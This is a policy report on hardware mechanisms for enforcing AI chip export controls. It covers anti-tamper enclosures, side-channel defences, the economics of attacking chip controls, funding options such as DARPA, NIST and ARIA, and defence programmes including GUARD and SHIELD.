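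In a *covertly adversarial* setting, the attacker will spend a lot of money but wants to avoid being caught. One example is a government secretly breaking an AI agreement it has signed. CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough in this setting if inspectors can visit occasionally. The inspectors would not have to examine every chip, because a cheat needs many chips to gain much. If a government has opened 500 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 100 at random has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one opened chip. If the government has opened only five, the chance drops to about 5 per cent, but five chips are of little use for training a large model. The calculation assumes that the seals work and that the inspector can choose any chip.

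In an *openly adversarial* setting, the attacker will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out. Smuggled chips in a hostile state fall into this category because no inspector will ever see them, and they need tamper-responsive protection. CNAS's eventual goal here is *tamper-proofing*. O'Gara and colleagues define a tamper-proof device as one that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat, so the same device can be tamper-proof against a smuggling ring but not against a state.

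CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. The estimate predates the attacks of 2025 and assumes that the companies are trying to achieve it.

### Anti-tamper methods

A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Sensors monitor the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, although its developers have so far tested the prototype only against metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and abnormal voltages or temperatures. The enclosure also needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the chip and open the enclosure undetected, perhaps while it was in transit.

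When the sensors detect a breach, the simplest response is to erase the secret keys, as some commercial security devices already do. This protects confidential data but may not stop the owner from using the chip, so the chip must be designed not to start without one of those keys. Petrie and Aarne also consider destroying the chip. Capacitors could release a surge of voltage into its circuits, or a thin layer of reactive material could burn them. Capacitors would be easier to add to existing designs.

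If an enclosure responds to tampering by destroying its chip, false alarms are expensive. Even if each enclosure gave only one false alarm per century on average, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

Heat is another difficulty. Engineers developed many of these methods for smartcards and other devices that use very little power, whereas an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the enclosure, and an attacker could get in through any opening made for it. Sealing a whole server or rack would be easier than sealing each chip, but a single breach would then expose many chips, and technicians could not open the enclosure to replace a failed part.

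A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) can protect a key without a battery. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences that make each piece of hardware unique. A PUF measures these differences and calculates a key from them whenever the device needs one, so there is no stored key for an attacker to find while the power is off. In the version most useful here, the measurements come from the enclosure. Cutting the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the right key and any data encrypted with it becomes unreadable.

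Petrie and Aarne describe several limits. Calculating the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure may also need active sensors. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits when the device uses it, and an attacker with the right equipment may be able to read it there. Finally, if the key only unlocks firmware that is the same on every chip, an attacker needs one readable copy of that firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, to get every captured chip working again.

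An attacker may also learn a key without reading it directly, because a chip's power use, timing and radio emissions can vary slightly with the secret values it is processing. Security engineers call these *side channels*. One defence is to make every calculation take the same time whatever the secret is. Another, *masking*, splits the secret into random pieces and processes them separately, so that no single measurement reveals much. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) proposes combining PUFs and masking with redundant calculations, which can expose induced errors. It also proposes making the hardware designs public and using imaging to check that a finished chip matches its design, so that users would not have to trust the manufacturer. These defences will need regular improvement. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers now use machine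 learning to defeat established protections against side channels, and that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper.

Secure updates let the manufacturer fix flaws it finds after sale. The chip checks that the manufacturer signed each update, and it keeps a version number in protected memory so that the owner cannot reinstall an older, flawed version. CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip whose firmware is out of date. Updates cannot fix flaws in the circuits, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install updates unless the chip will stop working without them.

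The security blocks that Petrie (2025) proposes for licensing likewise stop the chip by default. They do not need an "off" signal, which nobody can reliably send to a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has blocked outside signals.

### FIPS 140-3

The US government already has a standard for devices that protect keys, FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2019 as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*. A *cryptographic module* is the hardware or software that stores keys and performs encryption. Accredited laboratories test modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validate the results at one of four levels. The table below draws on a summary by the security company atsec (2019).

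| Level | Physical protection | Side channels | Operators must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Maker documents any defences | Nothing |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | Maker documents any defences | Their role or identity |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating; a response if someone opens a cover or door; protection from direct probing | Laboratory tests the defences | Their identity |
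| 4 | Detection and response around the whole module; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against induced errors | Laboratory tests the defences | Their identity, in more than one way |

Level 2 roughly resembles the tamper-evident protection that CNAS has in mind for covert attackers, and level 4 the tamper-responsive protection for open ones. But even level 4 certification does not show that a device can withstand a state. NIST's examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and the standard says that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". ISO/IEC (2024) sets out international test methods for side channels at levels 3 and 4, which are meant to be repeatable at moderate cost, but a state's laboratory would not limit itself to such tests.

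Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at level 4 in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM device. The makers disclose little about how the protections work, so outsiders cannot easily judge them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. All four products protect cryptographic processors, which do not have an AI chip's cooling problem. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding requirements for high-performance chips to the two highest levels.

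### The cost of defeating a control

NIST describes the aim of a security system as making the cost of an attack greater than the possible payoff. A control on AI chips can meet that standard without being unbreakable, but someone has to estimate what an attack would take. A useful estimate would include the money, time and skill needed to defeat the control on the first chip and then on each later one, and the share of chips the attacker ruins in the process.

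The first chip can be much harder to break than the rest. TEE.fail took a team of academic specialists to develop, but CyberInsider reports that they built their equipment for under $1,000. The attack itself takes three minutes, according to a description quoted by Schneier, and the equipment is reusable, so each additional machine costs very little to attack.

A control is also more robust if defeating it on one chip doesn't defeat it on every chip. If each chip has its own key, a stolen key lets an attacker impersonate only that chip, and the operator can stop accepting the key once the theft is discovered. A secret or software flaw shared by all the chips could let one attack work on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design of important parts between chips, so that an attack that works on one design fails on others. Replacing chips every few years also helps if the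 new generation fixes the old flaws.

The cost of each working chip that an attacker obtains is:

cost per working chip = (development cost ÷ number of chips attacked + cost per attempt) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The following figures are invented. A state has 10,000 locked chips, each worth $40,000 to it if unlocked. Developing a physical attack costs $50 million, or $5,000 for each chip attacked. Each attempt costs another $25,000 in specialist labour and laboratory time, and half of the attempts trigger the enclosure and destroy the chip. The cost per working chip is ($5,000 + $25,000) ÷ 0.5, or $60,000. The state would spend $300 million to obtain 5,000 working chips worth $200 million. It can break the control, and might break a few chips to prove it, but it would lose money doing so at scale. This calculation leaves out what the state paid for the chips.

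Now suppose the chips share a software flaw. Finding it still costs $50 million, but using it costs only $100 per chip and always works. The cost per working chip falls to $5,100, which makes the control nearly worthless.

The number of chips affects the two attacks very differently:

| Chips attacked | Physical attack, cost per working chip | Software attack, cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|
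| 1,000 | $150,000 | $50,100 |
| 10,000 | $60,000 | $5,100 |
| 466,000 | about $50,200 | about $210 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. At that scale, the cost of developing an attack hardly matters. The physical attack is still unprofitable because each attempt is expensive and often fails. A research programme aimed at hostile states should therefore focus more on the cost of attacking the ten-thousandth chip than on the cost of attacking the first.

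The answer also depends on what a working chip is worth to the attacker, which may be much more than its market price. A government that cannot get enough AI chips any other way might value each one at $70,000, which would make the physical attack on 10,000 chips worthwhile. Development time reduces that value. If the attack takes two years to develop and a chip is useful for three, the owner gets only one year of use. For some purposes the number of chips is irrelevant, since a spy who wants to copy an AI model from a protected chip may need to succeed only once.

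Few real figures are available for this calculation. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device of defeating the best enclosures is difficult to estimate. Independent teams paid to attack prototypes could produce better estimates. CNAS also recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips. However, an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence of security, because a state that had found a way in would gain more by keeping it secret.

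## Why fund this through a defence agency rather than industry, civilian agencies or charities?

Supporters of defence funding have to show that hardware controls need public money and that a defence agency would spend it better than a civilian agency or a charity. The argument for public money is stronger than the argument for a defence agency, except for research on attacks by states.

### Security that customers do not pay for

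Companies buying AI chips will pay for speed and for security that protects their own data, but they have little reason to pay for a feature that could slow the chips or report their location. The public gets most of the benefit of such a feature, such as less smuggling, while the manufacturer pays to design it and may lose sales to a competitor that leaves it out. Companies therefore invest too little in these features, a problem economists call a *market failure*.

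The argument may apply even to security that AI companies need for themselves. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington innovation policy think tank, told the US government that AI developers and computing firms were racing one another, so a company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers might fall behind. IFP called this "a clear market failure". In an essay on hardware verification, IFP adds that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build the technology, and that the market would be too slow for the data centres planned for the next few years. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG study, so this is an advocate's assessment.

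But customers do want some of the same research. Anyone who copies an AI model's *weights*, its learned parameters, has the model, so a developer may want a *rate limiter*, which restricts how fast data can leave the machine that stores the weights. Copying 500 gigabytes at 1 megabyte per second would take almost six days, giving the developer time to notice. CNAS reports that leading AI developers want better physical security and confidential computing, and argues that research to protect their models would also make hardware controls more robust. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has offered funding for work on HEMs, notes that AI companies are hiring hardware security specialists.

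IFP's essay compares verification hardware to the odometer. Before cars had odometers, buyers could not tell how heavily a car had been used and were reluctant to buy. Once sellers could prove the mileage, the market thrived. AI developers might likewise pay for hardware that lets them prove how they trained a model. But the comparison applies only when a chip's owner wants to provide proof, and a smuggler will not pay for a licence check that shuts down smuggled chips.

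Chip companies could afford this research but have too little reason to do it. IFP estimates that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could produce a mature prototype, at readiness level 5 or 6. That is about $10 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of DARPA's 2026 budget, while IFP puts private spending on AI in the trillions. A grant would pay for the research but would not give companies a reason to install the resulting controls. The market-failure argument therefore supports a legal requirement or a commercial incentive as much as it supports grants, and it gives no reason to prefer the Department of Defense over any other public funder.

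Chip companies also have the designs and many of the engineers. CNAS calls Nvidia, Intel and AMD "uniquely positioned" to do the research and sees government-funded work as a complement for riskier projects. This is compatible with much of IFP's argument, because a company can know how to build something without having a reason to do so.

Longview describes an early prototype of location verification that illustrates the difficulty for outsiders. The prototype relies on the server's main processor being trustworthy, which is a weak assumption after the key thefts of 2025. Longview suggests having the GPU sign its own replies or giving it an encrypted channel to the landmark server, but both solutions depend on what Nvidia's hardware allows. An outside team has more freedom with an enclosure or an interlock, because these sit around the chip or in its data path.

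### Knowledge of how states attack hardware

According to IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), hacking and espionage by states may exceed what even the richest companies can counter alone, and only governments have the necessary legal powers and intelligence. CNAS says that US intelligence agencies have experience defending hardware against sophisticated attacks. A company's engineers can read published research but may not know which attack methods a foreign laboratory has perfected in secret.

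Much of the relevant knowledge is public, though. University researchers developed the TEE.fail attack cheaply and published it. Classified knowledge probably matters more for attacks that require laboratories few academics can afford.

The agencies that hold this knowledge could also share it without paying for the research. IAPS proposes giving AI developers and computing companies classified briefings on threats. It also wants NIST to write security standards for AI systems with the National Security Agency and the US civilian cybersecurity agency. It asks both civilian and defence agencies to fund AI security research.

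Using secret knowledge makes open research harder, and IFP considers openness vital. Outside experts need to examine a design to find its flaws and confirm that it has no back door. A defence agency could publish the designs and use classified methods only to attack the prototypes. But if the prototypes survived, outsiders would have to take the agency's word for it, which foreign buyers in particular might refuse to do.

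Longview also doubts that any research can achieve much against a state. It thinks a rival state willing to tamper openly would probably succeed, and that ordinary companies can be checked without HEMs. The best target, in its view, is an attacker who wants to cheat but fears discovery. This weakens the case for a defence programme that aims for an unbreakable chip. There is a better case for one that aims to make attacks expensive, a goal Longview also supports. A defence agency is well placed to estimate what an attack would cost a state.

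### Tolerance of failure and an early start

DARPA expects many projects to fail, and it can pay several teams to try different approaches to the same problem. This suits research on tamper-responsive enclosures, since nobody yet knows which design could withstand a state's attacks while letting out enough heat. A chip company working to a product schedule has less room for such experiments. IFP expects disconnected academic grants, unlike DARPA's approach, to produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to the most advanced hardware.

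Civilian agencies can work this way too. The US Department of Energy has ARPA-E, which is modelled on DARPA, and Britain has ARIA. IFP notes in its advice to the government that a 2010 law lets the heads of US federal agencies offer prizes for technical goals. It also considers a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit team with one technical goal, a promising alternative to a DARPA-style programme. DARPA's practical advantage is that it already has the budget and programme managers, which a new civilian body would have to acquire.

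The argument for starting early is that new chips take years to design. CNAS warns that hurried designs could force a sharp trade-off between security and usability. On this view, $30 million is a modest price for a tested design, even if nobody ever uses it.

However, IFP's complaint that industry would be too slow also applies to its own proposal. A three-year programme that began in early 2027 would deliver its prototype in early 2030. If manufacturers then took the estimated one to four years to add the control, the first chips with it would appear between 2031 and 2034, after many of the data centres IFP has in mind had been built. Starting later would be worse, but this timeline is a reason to prefer faster methods where they are secure enough. Longview wants mechanisms that developers can put into use within one to five years, and it prefers firmware updates and retrofits to new chip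 designs.

Basic location checks don't need a large research programme. Brass and Aarne estimate that they would cost less than $1 million, under a thirtieth of the cost of IFP's programme, and Nvidia already offers its own software for this. Longview has offered to fund a prototype that would locate chips to within about 100 to 500 km. Stopping a determined owner from extracting a chip's key is harder, and a better use of defence money.

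### Export licences as an alternative to grants

CNAS suggests exempting chips with approved security features from future export restrictions, which would reward companies with access to markets. It also suggests that, for sales to a country such as Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates, the Commerce Department apply a *presumption of approval* to chips with secure location verification, meaning that officials would normally grant the licence. Chips without the feature would face a *presumption of denial*.

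BIS raised the possibility of such an exchange in October 2023, when it asked for proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large AI models and said that it could exempt chips with such features from some export controls. CNAS gives gaming GPUs as a possible example. If a secure limit on the links between these chips prevented anyone from building a training cluster, companies could export them freely for games.

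A company deciding whether to develop a feature for this reason might estimate:

expected gain = extra profit from the market × increase in the chance of a licence × chance that the rule still applies when the chip is ready

For illustration, suppose a market would bring $1 billion in profit and the feature raises the chance of a licence from 20 to 90 per cent. If the company thinks the rule has a 50 per cent chance of lasting, the expected gain is $350 million, more than ten times the cost of IFP's programme. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected gain is $70 million. These figures are invented, and the company would have to subtract the cost of adding the feature and any sales lost because of it.

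A recent rule may have made the incentive of an easier licence for chips with approved security features more valuable to manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

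US export policy also offers a partial precedent for granting market access on conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials consider sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case if the exporter meets certain security requirements. The law firm Finnegan lists the main ones: adequate supply for US buyers, no diversion, a 50 per cent cap on shipments to China and Macau, customer checks, and independent US tests of the chips' performance. These conditions mostly concern the exporter's conduct, and the tests measure how powerful a chip is, not whether it resists tampering.

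The main weakness of licence incentives is that export rules can change faster than companies can design chips. The US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule. A company that had started designing a chip to suit the rule would have lost its reason for doing so within four months. Longview's call for proposals has a similar problem, because it cited US export requirements for rate limits on model weights in certain countries, which appear to have been part of the same rule.

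An incentive also encourages companies to install the cheapest feature that qualifies, so officials need a way to tell a strong control from a weak one. If they approve a weak one, the chips will already be abroad when someone discovers the flaw. Publicly funded research could supply the tests and evidence for setting the standard, and the licence could then give companies a reason to meet it.

A legal mandate would not necessarily produce new research either. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require, within a year of enactment, a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad, using techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A manufacturer could meet this requirement with existing technology.

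IFP proposes a different exchange, in which the US government would create special zones where companies could get permits and power for data centres faster, but would have to protect these facilities against attacks by nation states. This would give AI developers a commercial reason to buy secure hardware, but would not affect smuggled chips.

### NIST and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

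NIST could turn research results into standards that buyers and regulators can refer to. CNAS wants it to collect the existing standards for AI hardware security and fill the gaps. The existing standards include Caliptra, an open specification for hardware-level chip security from an industry group that includes almost every large chip and computing company. IAPS asked NIST to commission a feasibility study of timing-based location checks. That request came before Nvidia's software, so a study now would be more useful if it tested the method against owners trying to defeat it.

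NIST also manages the government's civilian chip research programme, for which Congress provided $11 billion in 2022. The largest part was the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a partnership between government, companies and universities. In December 2024, CNAS recommended that Natcast, the non-profit that ran the NSTC, announce a programme or "grand challenge" on HEMs. In March 2025, IFP recommended that the NSTC coordinate its members' work on hardware vulnerabilities and make the resulting intellectual property widely available.

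Natcast can no longer take up the advice because it laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. Under its agreement with the government, it was to receive more than $7.4 billion, nearly all of its funding, according to the Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025). The department declared the agreement void in August 2025 on the ground that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. The Justice Department had informally advised that administration that the arrangement was legal, but later called its own advice flawed, according to Zhang's *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (2025).

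According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the government later recovered most of the money it had paid out but lost $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning. In April 2026, the Commerce Department published a charter under which it would run the NSTC itself. GAO found that the department lacked a sufficiently detailed plan for doing this, and the department agreed to prepare one. The law requires the department to establish the NSTC together with the Secretary of Defense, but as of May 2026 Commerce officials had not yet engaged with the Department of Defense.

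The Commerce Department has also cancelled or paused the awards under NIST's advanced packaging programme, which CNAS had suggested for developing tamper-proof casings. The department had awarded three projects $100 million each in January 2025. By July 2026, it had cancelled $7.8 billion in awards across all its chip research programmes and spent $506.8 million, about $347 million of it on research inside government agencies.

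Much of the money is therefore still available, but on different terms. Zhang reports that NIST now describes its approach as "venture capital-style". The agency is accepting proposals until September 2029 for at least $10 million, and strongly recommends that applicants offer taxpayers a financial return. Two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected the department to speed up companies' products in exchange for shares, instead of paying for risky exploratory research.

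The awards so far fit that expectation fairly well. GAO lists three, worth $900 million in total, for a new light source for chipmaking, the use of AI to develop materials, and chips for harsh environments. All three companies are giving the government shares. A further nine preliminary awards, worth about $2 billion, are for quantum computing. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reports four more for power electronics, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026) adds an award of up to $38 million for a quantum-computing company. None of these projects concerns the security of AI chips.

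A team working on hardware controls could still apply, and IFP's $30 million programme would be large enough. But the programme is supposed to produce an open design that any company can use, so the team would have little to sell and the government would be unlikely to earn a return.

### ARIA and private grants

ARIA, which commissioned the 2025 flexHEG study, is a British civilian agency. CNAS suggests that working with ARIA could speed up research on HEMs and the discovery of flaws in existing chips. Other countries could also find ARIA's results easier to accept because they would not come from the US military. But the British government has no authority over the American companies that design the leading AI chips, and it cannot offer them easier US export licences.

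Longview planned to award between $2 million and $10 million through its call for proposals, at most a third of the cost of IFP's programme. Individuals, universities, companies and non-profit organisations from any country could apply. The call covered location checks, offline licensing, rate limiters, and sensors for inferring what a chip is doing from its power use or heat. It also covered secure enclosures that fit existing Nvidia GPUs, and teams that would try to break new prototypes and the security features of current chips. Longview was particularly interested in flaws that a manufacturer cannot fix after making the chip.

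Longview was also considering a grant of $2 million to $10 million to start a focused research organisation that would build working guarantee processors within two to three years. That schedule is ambitious for the money, and Longview says the design would take many person-years to build and secure. It also offered to pay for a plan for a larger effort on tamper resistance, such as a DARPA programme, which suggests it sees private funding partly as preparation for public funding.

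Other private money goes to policy research. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving supports the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, which is investigating why companies fail to comply with chip export controls and how government agencies could enforce them together. An outside group is freer to criticise those agencies than a team they pay.

| Funder | Money and status in late 2026 | What it can do that DARPA cannot | What DARPA can do that it cannot |
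|---|---|---|---|
| Chip companies | Ample money, weak incentive | Put a control into their own products | Pay for a feature that has no customers |
| NIST | Runs the civilian chip research budget, now focused on commercial returns | Set standards and validate products against them | Draw on long experience of short, risky programmes with competing teams |
| NSTC | Operator closed; no detailed plan for its replacement as of August | Bring competing companies together to share solutions | Start a programme soon |
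| ARIA | Commissioned the 2025 flexHEG study | Fund work from outside the United States and its military | Work closely with US defence and intelligence agencies |
| Longview | $2 million to $10 million in one call | Make small grants without government approval | Pay for a large programme and use classified knowledge |

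## Which existing defence programmes have built parts of the technology?

US defence programmes have worked on several parts of a hardware control, mainly to protect military equipment. These parts include a separate root of trust for Nvidia GPUs, a hardened processor to sit beside commercial chips, and tamper-sensing tags smaller than a grain of sand. No public defence programme appears to be aimed specifically at governing AI chips.

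### GUARD

The closest match is GUARD, a Microelectronics Commons project that pairs Nvidia GPUs with a separate security device. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman leads it through the Midwest Microelectronics Consortium (MMEC), one of the Commons' eight hubs. Officials announced the project in September 2024 as the "Validated GPU Based Secure Processing Module", with a $4.8 million award. MMEC's *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)* (2026) uses the project's current name.

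The US military wants to run AI close to the fighting, where an enemy could capture the computer. It needs small, light, low-power modules that keep their contents secret. Ankur Srivastava, whose research group is part of the funded team, says in the University of Maryland's *UMD, Partners Receive $31M for Semiconductor Research* that conventional security measures focus on a computer's main processor, although GPUs increasingly do the heavy computing.

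Nvidia's chips already have secure boot, encrypted memory and trusted execution environments. GUARD adds a device that the Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* calls a "root of security". It protects stored data and checks that the surroundings are safe before it lets the GPU process critical information. The team is also working on side-channel attacks during start-up. The University of Maryland looks for leaks and other weaknesses, and the research organisation Battelle models the security of the design.

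GUARD aims to raise the combined technology from technology readiness level (TRL) 2 or 3 to level 5, at which the parts work together in conditions resembling real use. Level 5 is the lower end of the range that IFP expects its proposed $30 million programme to reach. GUARD is cheaper partly because it builds on Northrop Grumman's existing security technology, and its full cost is probably more than $4.8 million. The University of Maryland reports that MMEC's five projects received about $31 million for their first year, out of a proposed $130 million over four years.

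GUARD is still running. MMEC (2026) announced in May that GUARD and three other projects would share $44.5 million in second-year awards, without giving individual amounts. NSTXL has also issued a third-year call for projects that began with the 2024 awards. MMEC's August 2026 fact sheet gives no test results or current readiness level, so the team's progress is unclear.

Nvidia has a modest role in the project. The Department of Defense describes the company as supplying commercial GPUs, and MMEC now lists its role as technical consultation. Its involvement is useful because outsiders struggle to add security to a chip without the designer's help, but it does not commit Nvidia to changing its products.

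Like an iPhone's security module, GUARD protects a chip on behalf of its owner, so it can succeed where an export control would fail. Suppose an enemy captures a GUARD module, the security device doesn't start the GPU, and a technician moves the GPU to an ordinary circuit board. If the GPU works there but the military's data and AI model stay secret, GUARD has worked, but an export control would have failed because a smuggler wants the GPU itself. An export control would need a GPU that can't run without its security device, or an enclosure that disables the GPU when someone tries to separate the two.

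A military user will also install updates and report faults, which the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to do. A small battlefield module is easier to seal than a data-centre chip because it gives off much less heat.

Some of the work should still carry over. A guarantee processor or licensing device would also need to check certain conditions before allowing a GPU to run. If the team publishes measurements of what an Nvidia GPU leaks during start-up, those would help anyone trying to protect the GPU's keys.

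### ARC-V

ARC-V is developing a processor that could be a starting point for a guarantee processor. Idaho Scientific, now part of General Dynamics Mission Systems, is making a security-hardened *chiplet* (a small chip that manufacturers package together with others) so that companies can use powerful but vulnerable commercial electronics in sensitive systems. The Department of Defense lists an award of $7.8 million for the project, and 3D InCites' *SWAP Hub Earns DoW Year 2 Award Investment from NSTXL* (2026) gives a figure of $12.5 million for the whole programme.

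The chiplet combines a low-power processor design from Synopsys with Idaho Scientific's Helios Memory Guard, which protects the memory and the start-up process. The chiplet should reject instructions that do not come from a legitimate source, whereas ordinary processors run almost any instruction they receive, including a hacker's. The Department of Defense also expects the chiplet to resist some physical attacks, such as a *cold boot* attack, in which someone reads data that remains in the memory after the power goes off. Arizona State University's *A Microelectronics Commons regional innovation hub* also lists resistance to side channels.

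The team planned to spend the first of three years on the design and a simulation. In September 2025, General Dynamics Mission Systems (2025) reported "major functional milestones" in joining the two technologies. The project won second-year funding in April 2026. If the three years began with the award in September 2024, the chiplet should be ready in late 2027.

A chiplet like this could check licences, count computation and sign reports. It probably could not inspect everything that enters and leaves an AI chip, as a guarantee processor must, because its designers optimised it for low power in small military devices. Faster circuits would have to handle the data while the chiplet applied the rules. Idaho Scientific intends to sell the design commercially and mentions data servers, banking and telecommunications as possible markets, where customers would also be buying it to protect themselves.

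A smaller Commons project, IMCRYPTO, addresses part of the speed problem. With a $2.8 million award, the University of Notre Dame is leading work on a circuit that encrypts data inside the memory where it is stored. The project aims to run a common type of encryption at five times the throughput of current designs, with a sixtieth of the energy use. A guarantee processor would need fast encryption because it has to encrypt an AI chip's results before they leave the enclosure.

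### PoSiP and SAMSE

The Army Research Laboratory's PoSiP project is developing a way to destroy a chip when someone tampers with it. The laboratory is using $0.60 million to improve an ink made from porous silicon, a reactive form of silicon full of tiny holes. A manufacturer could print the ink onto a device, and setting it off would destroy the electronics. The U.S. Army's *Army researcher defends dissertation, pursues safeguarded technology* describes how Wayne Churaman, who leads the laboratory's work on reactive materials for chips, also studied porous silicon as a propellant for miniature thrusters.

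The project is trying to make the ink easier to print, longer-lasting and more consistent in its effects. All three matter for AI chips. A chip may be in use for several years, so the ink must stay effective that long, and a weak reaction might leave the chip repairable. The ink only destroys the chip, so something else has to detect tampering and trigger the ink, with very few false alarms. A data-centre operator would also want proof that ink on a hot chip could not ignite by accident.

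SAMSE, a $0.99 million Army project, focuses on testing chips that combine several chiplets in one package. This increasingly common design can hide weaknesses from older inspection methods. The team is surveying the most advanced of these devices for secure military computing, including their security features and publicly known vulnerabilities, and collecting the tools and techniques that evaluators need. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also combine processors and memory in one package, so a laboratory could adapt some of these methods to estimate the cost of breaking a control on an AI chip.

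The Department of Defense describes the aims of PoSiP and SAMSE but gives no results for either. Along with GUARD and ARC-V, they received initial awards of about $14.2 million, a little under half the cost of IFP's proposed programme.

### SHIELD

DARPA began the Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) programme in 2014 to keep counterfeit chips out of military equipment. Counterfeiters take chips from discarded electronics, alter them and sell them as new. DARPA (2014) linked more than a million suspect parts to known supply-chain compromises over the previous two years.

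DARPA's solution was a tag, called a *dielet*, that a manufacturer could hide in a chip's packaging. Each measured 0.1 by 0.1 millimetres and held about 100,000 transistors, including an encryption engine, key storage and a radio. According to Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015), DARPA awarded contracts of $12.3 million to Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million to SRI International and $4.1 million to Draper. In 2016 it took up a $7.3 million option for the second phase of Northrop Grumman's work.

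*Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from around 2019 by AFCEA, the association for military communications and electronics, explains how the system works. At the factory, a reader records the tag's identity, which comes from a physical unclonable function, and a server stores it. Later, an inspector touches the chip with a wand connected to a smartphone, and radio waves from the wand power the tag. The server sends a challenge through the wand, and only the genuine tag can calculate the correct answer. The server can also keep a history of where inspectors have scanned the chip.

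The tag has sensors that record attempts to X-ray or heat the chip, open its package or remove it from its circuit board. The sensors work without power, which is attractive for hardware controls because tamper-responsive enclosures usually need a battery. The tag is also fragile, so that nobody can move it intact to another chip.

SHIELD reached TRL 6, and Serge Leef, the DARPA programme manager, put the cost of a tag at less than one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices. SRI International placed a tag in the package of a commercial Xilinx chip. DARPA was then looking for organisations to take over the technology, and Leef mentioned a large defence contractor, a future weapons platform and several semiconductor companies that might license it. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* now lists the programme as complete, but names no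 product that uses the tags.

For AI chips, the tags would be most useful to inspectors. An inspector in a data centre could scan a sample of GPUs to confirm that they were the ones the manufacturer had sold there, without relying on the GPUs' own keys. Someone has to be beside the chip to scan it, so the tags cannot replace remote location checks. A tag may also destroy itself when someone attacks it, but this only leaves evidence of the attack and does not stop the AI chip next to it from working.

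DARPA wanted to make counterfeiting too slow and complicated to be worth the money. Many counterfeit parts are cheap, so even modest protection may be enough to deter counterfeiters. But a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars would justify a much more expensive attack on its tag.

### SSITH

DARPA launched System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH) in 2017 to counter attacks made through software, because software companies kept issuing updates for flaws whose underlying cause was in the hardware. It aimed to develop processors that would block whole classes of attack, such as injected code and *buffer errors*, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory it should use. One participant, Draper, received a contract worth up to $9.8 million.

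Some teams attached hidden labels to data so that the processor could spot unauthorised use. The University of Michigan's Morpheus processor instead keeps changing internal details that an attacker needs to know. In early tests it made these changes every 50 milliseconds, so whatever an attacker learned soon went out of date. Todd Austin, who helped develop it, reported an average slowdown of 2 per cent, a worst case of 7 per cent, and an 8 per cent increase in chip area.

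From July to October 2020, DARPA invited outside researchers to attack the designs in a contest called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). The teams had not yet manufactured their processors and instead emulated them on *field-programmable gate arrays* (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange. Researchers accessed the FPGAs through Amazon's cloud. The emulated processors ran deliberately vulnerable programs that an attacker could have exploited on ordinary hardware. Researchers could also write their own vulnerable programs to test the designers' claims.

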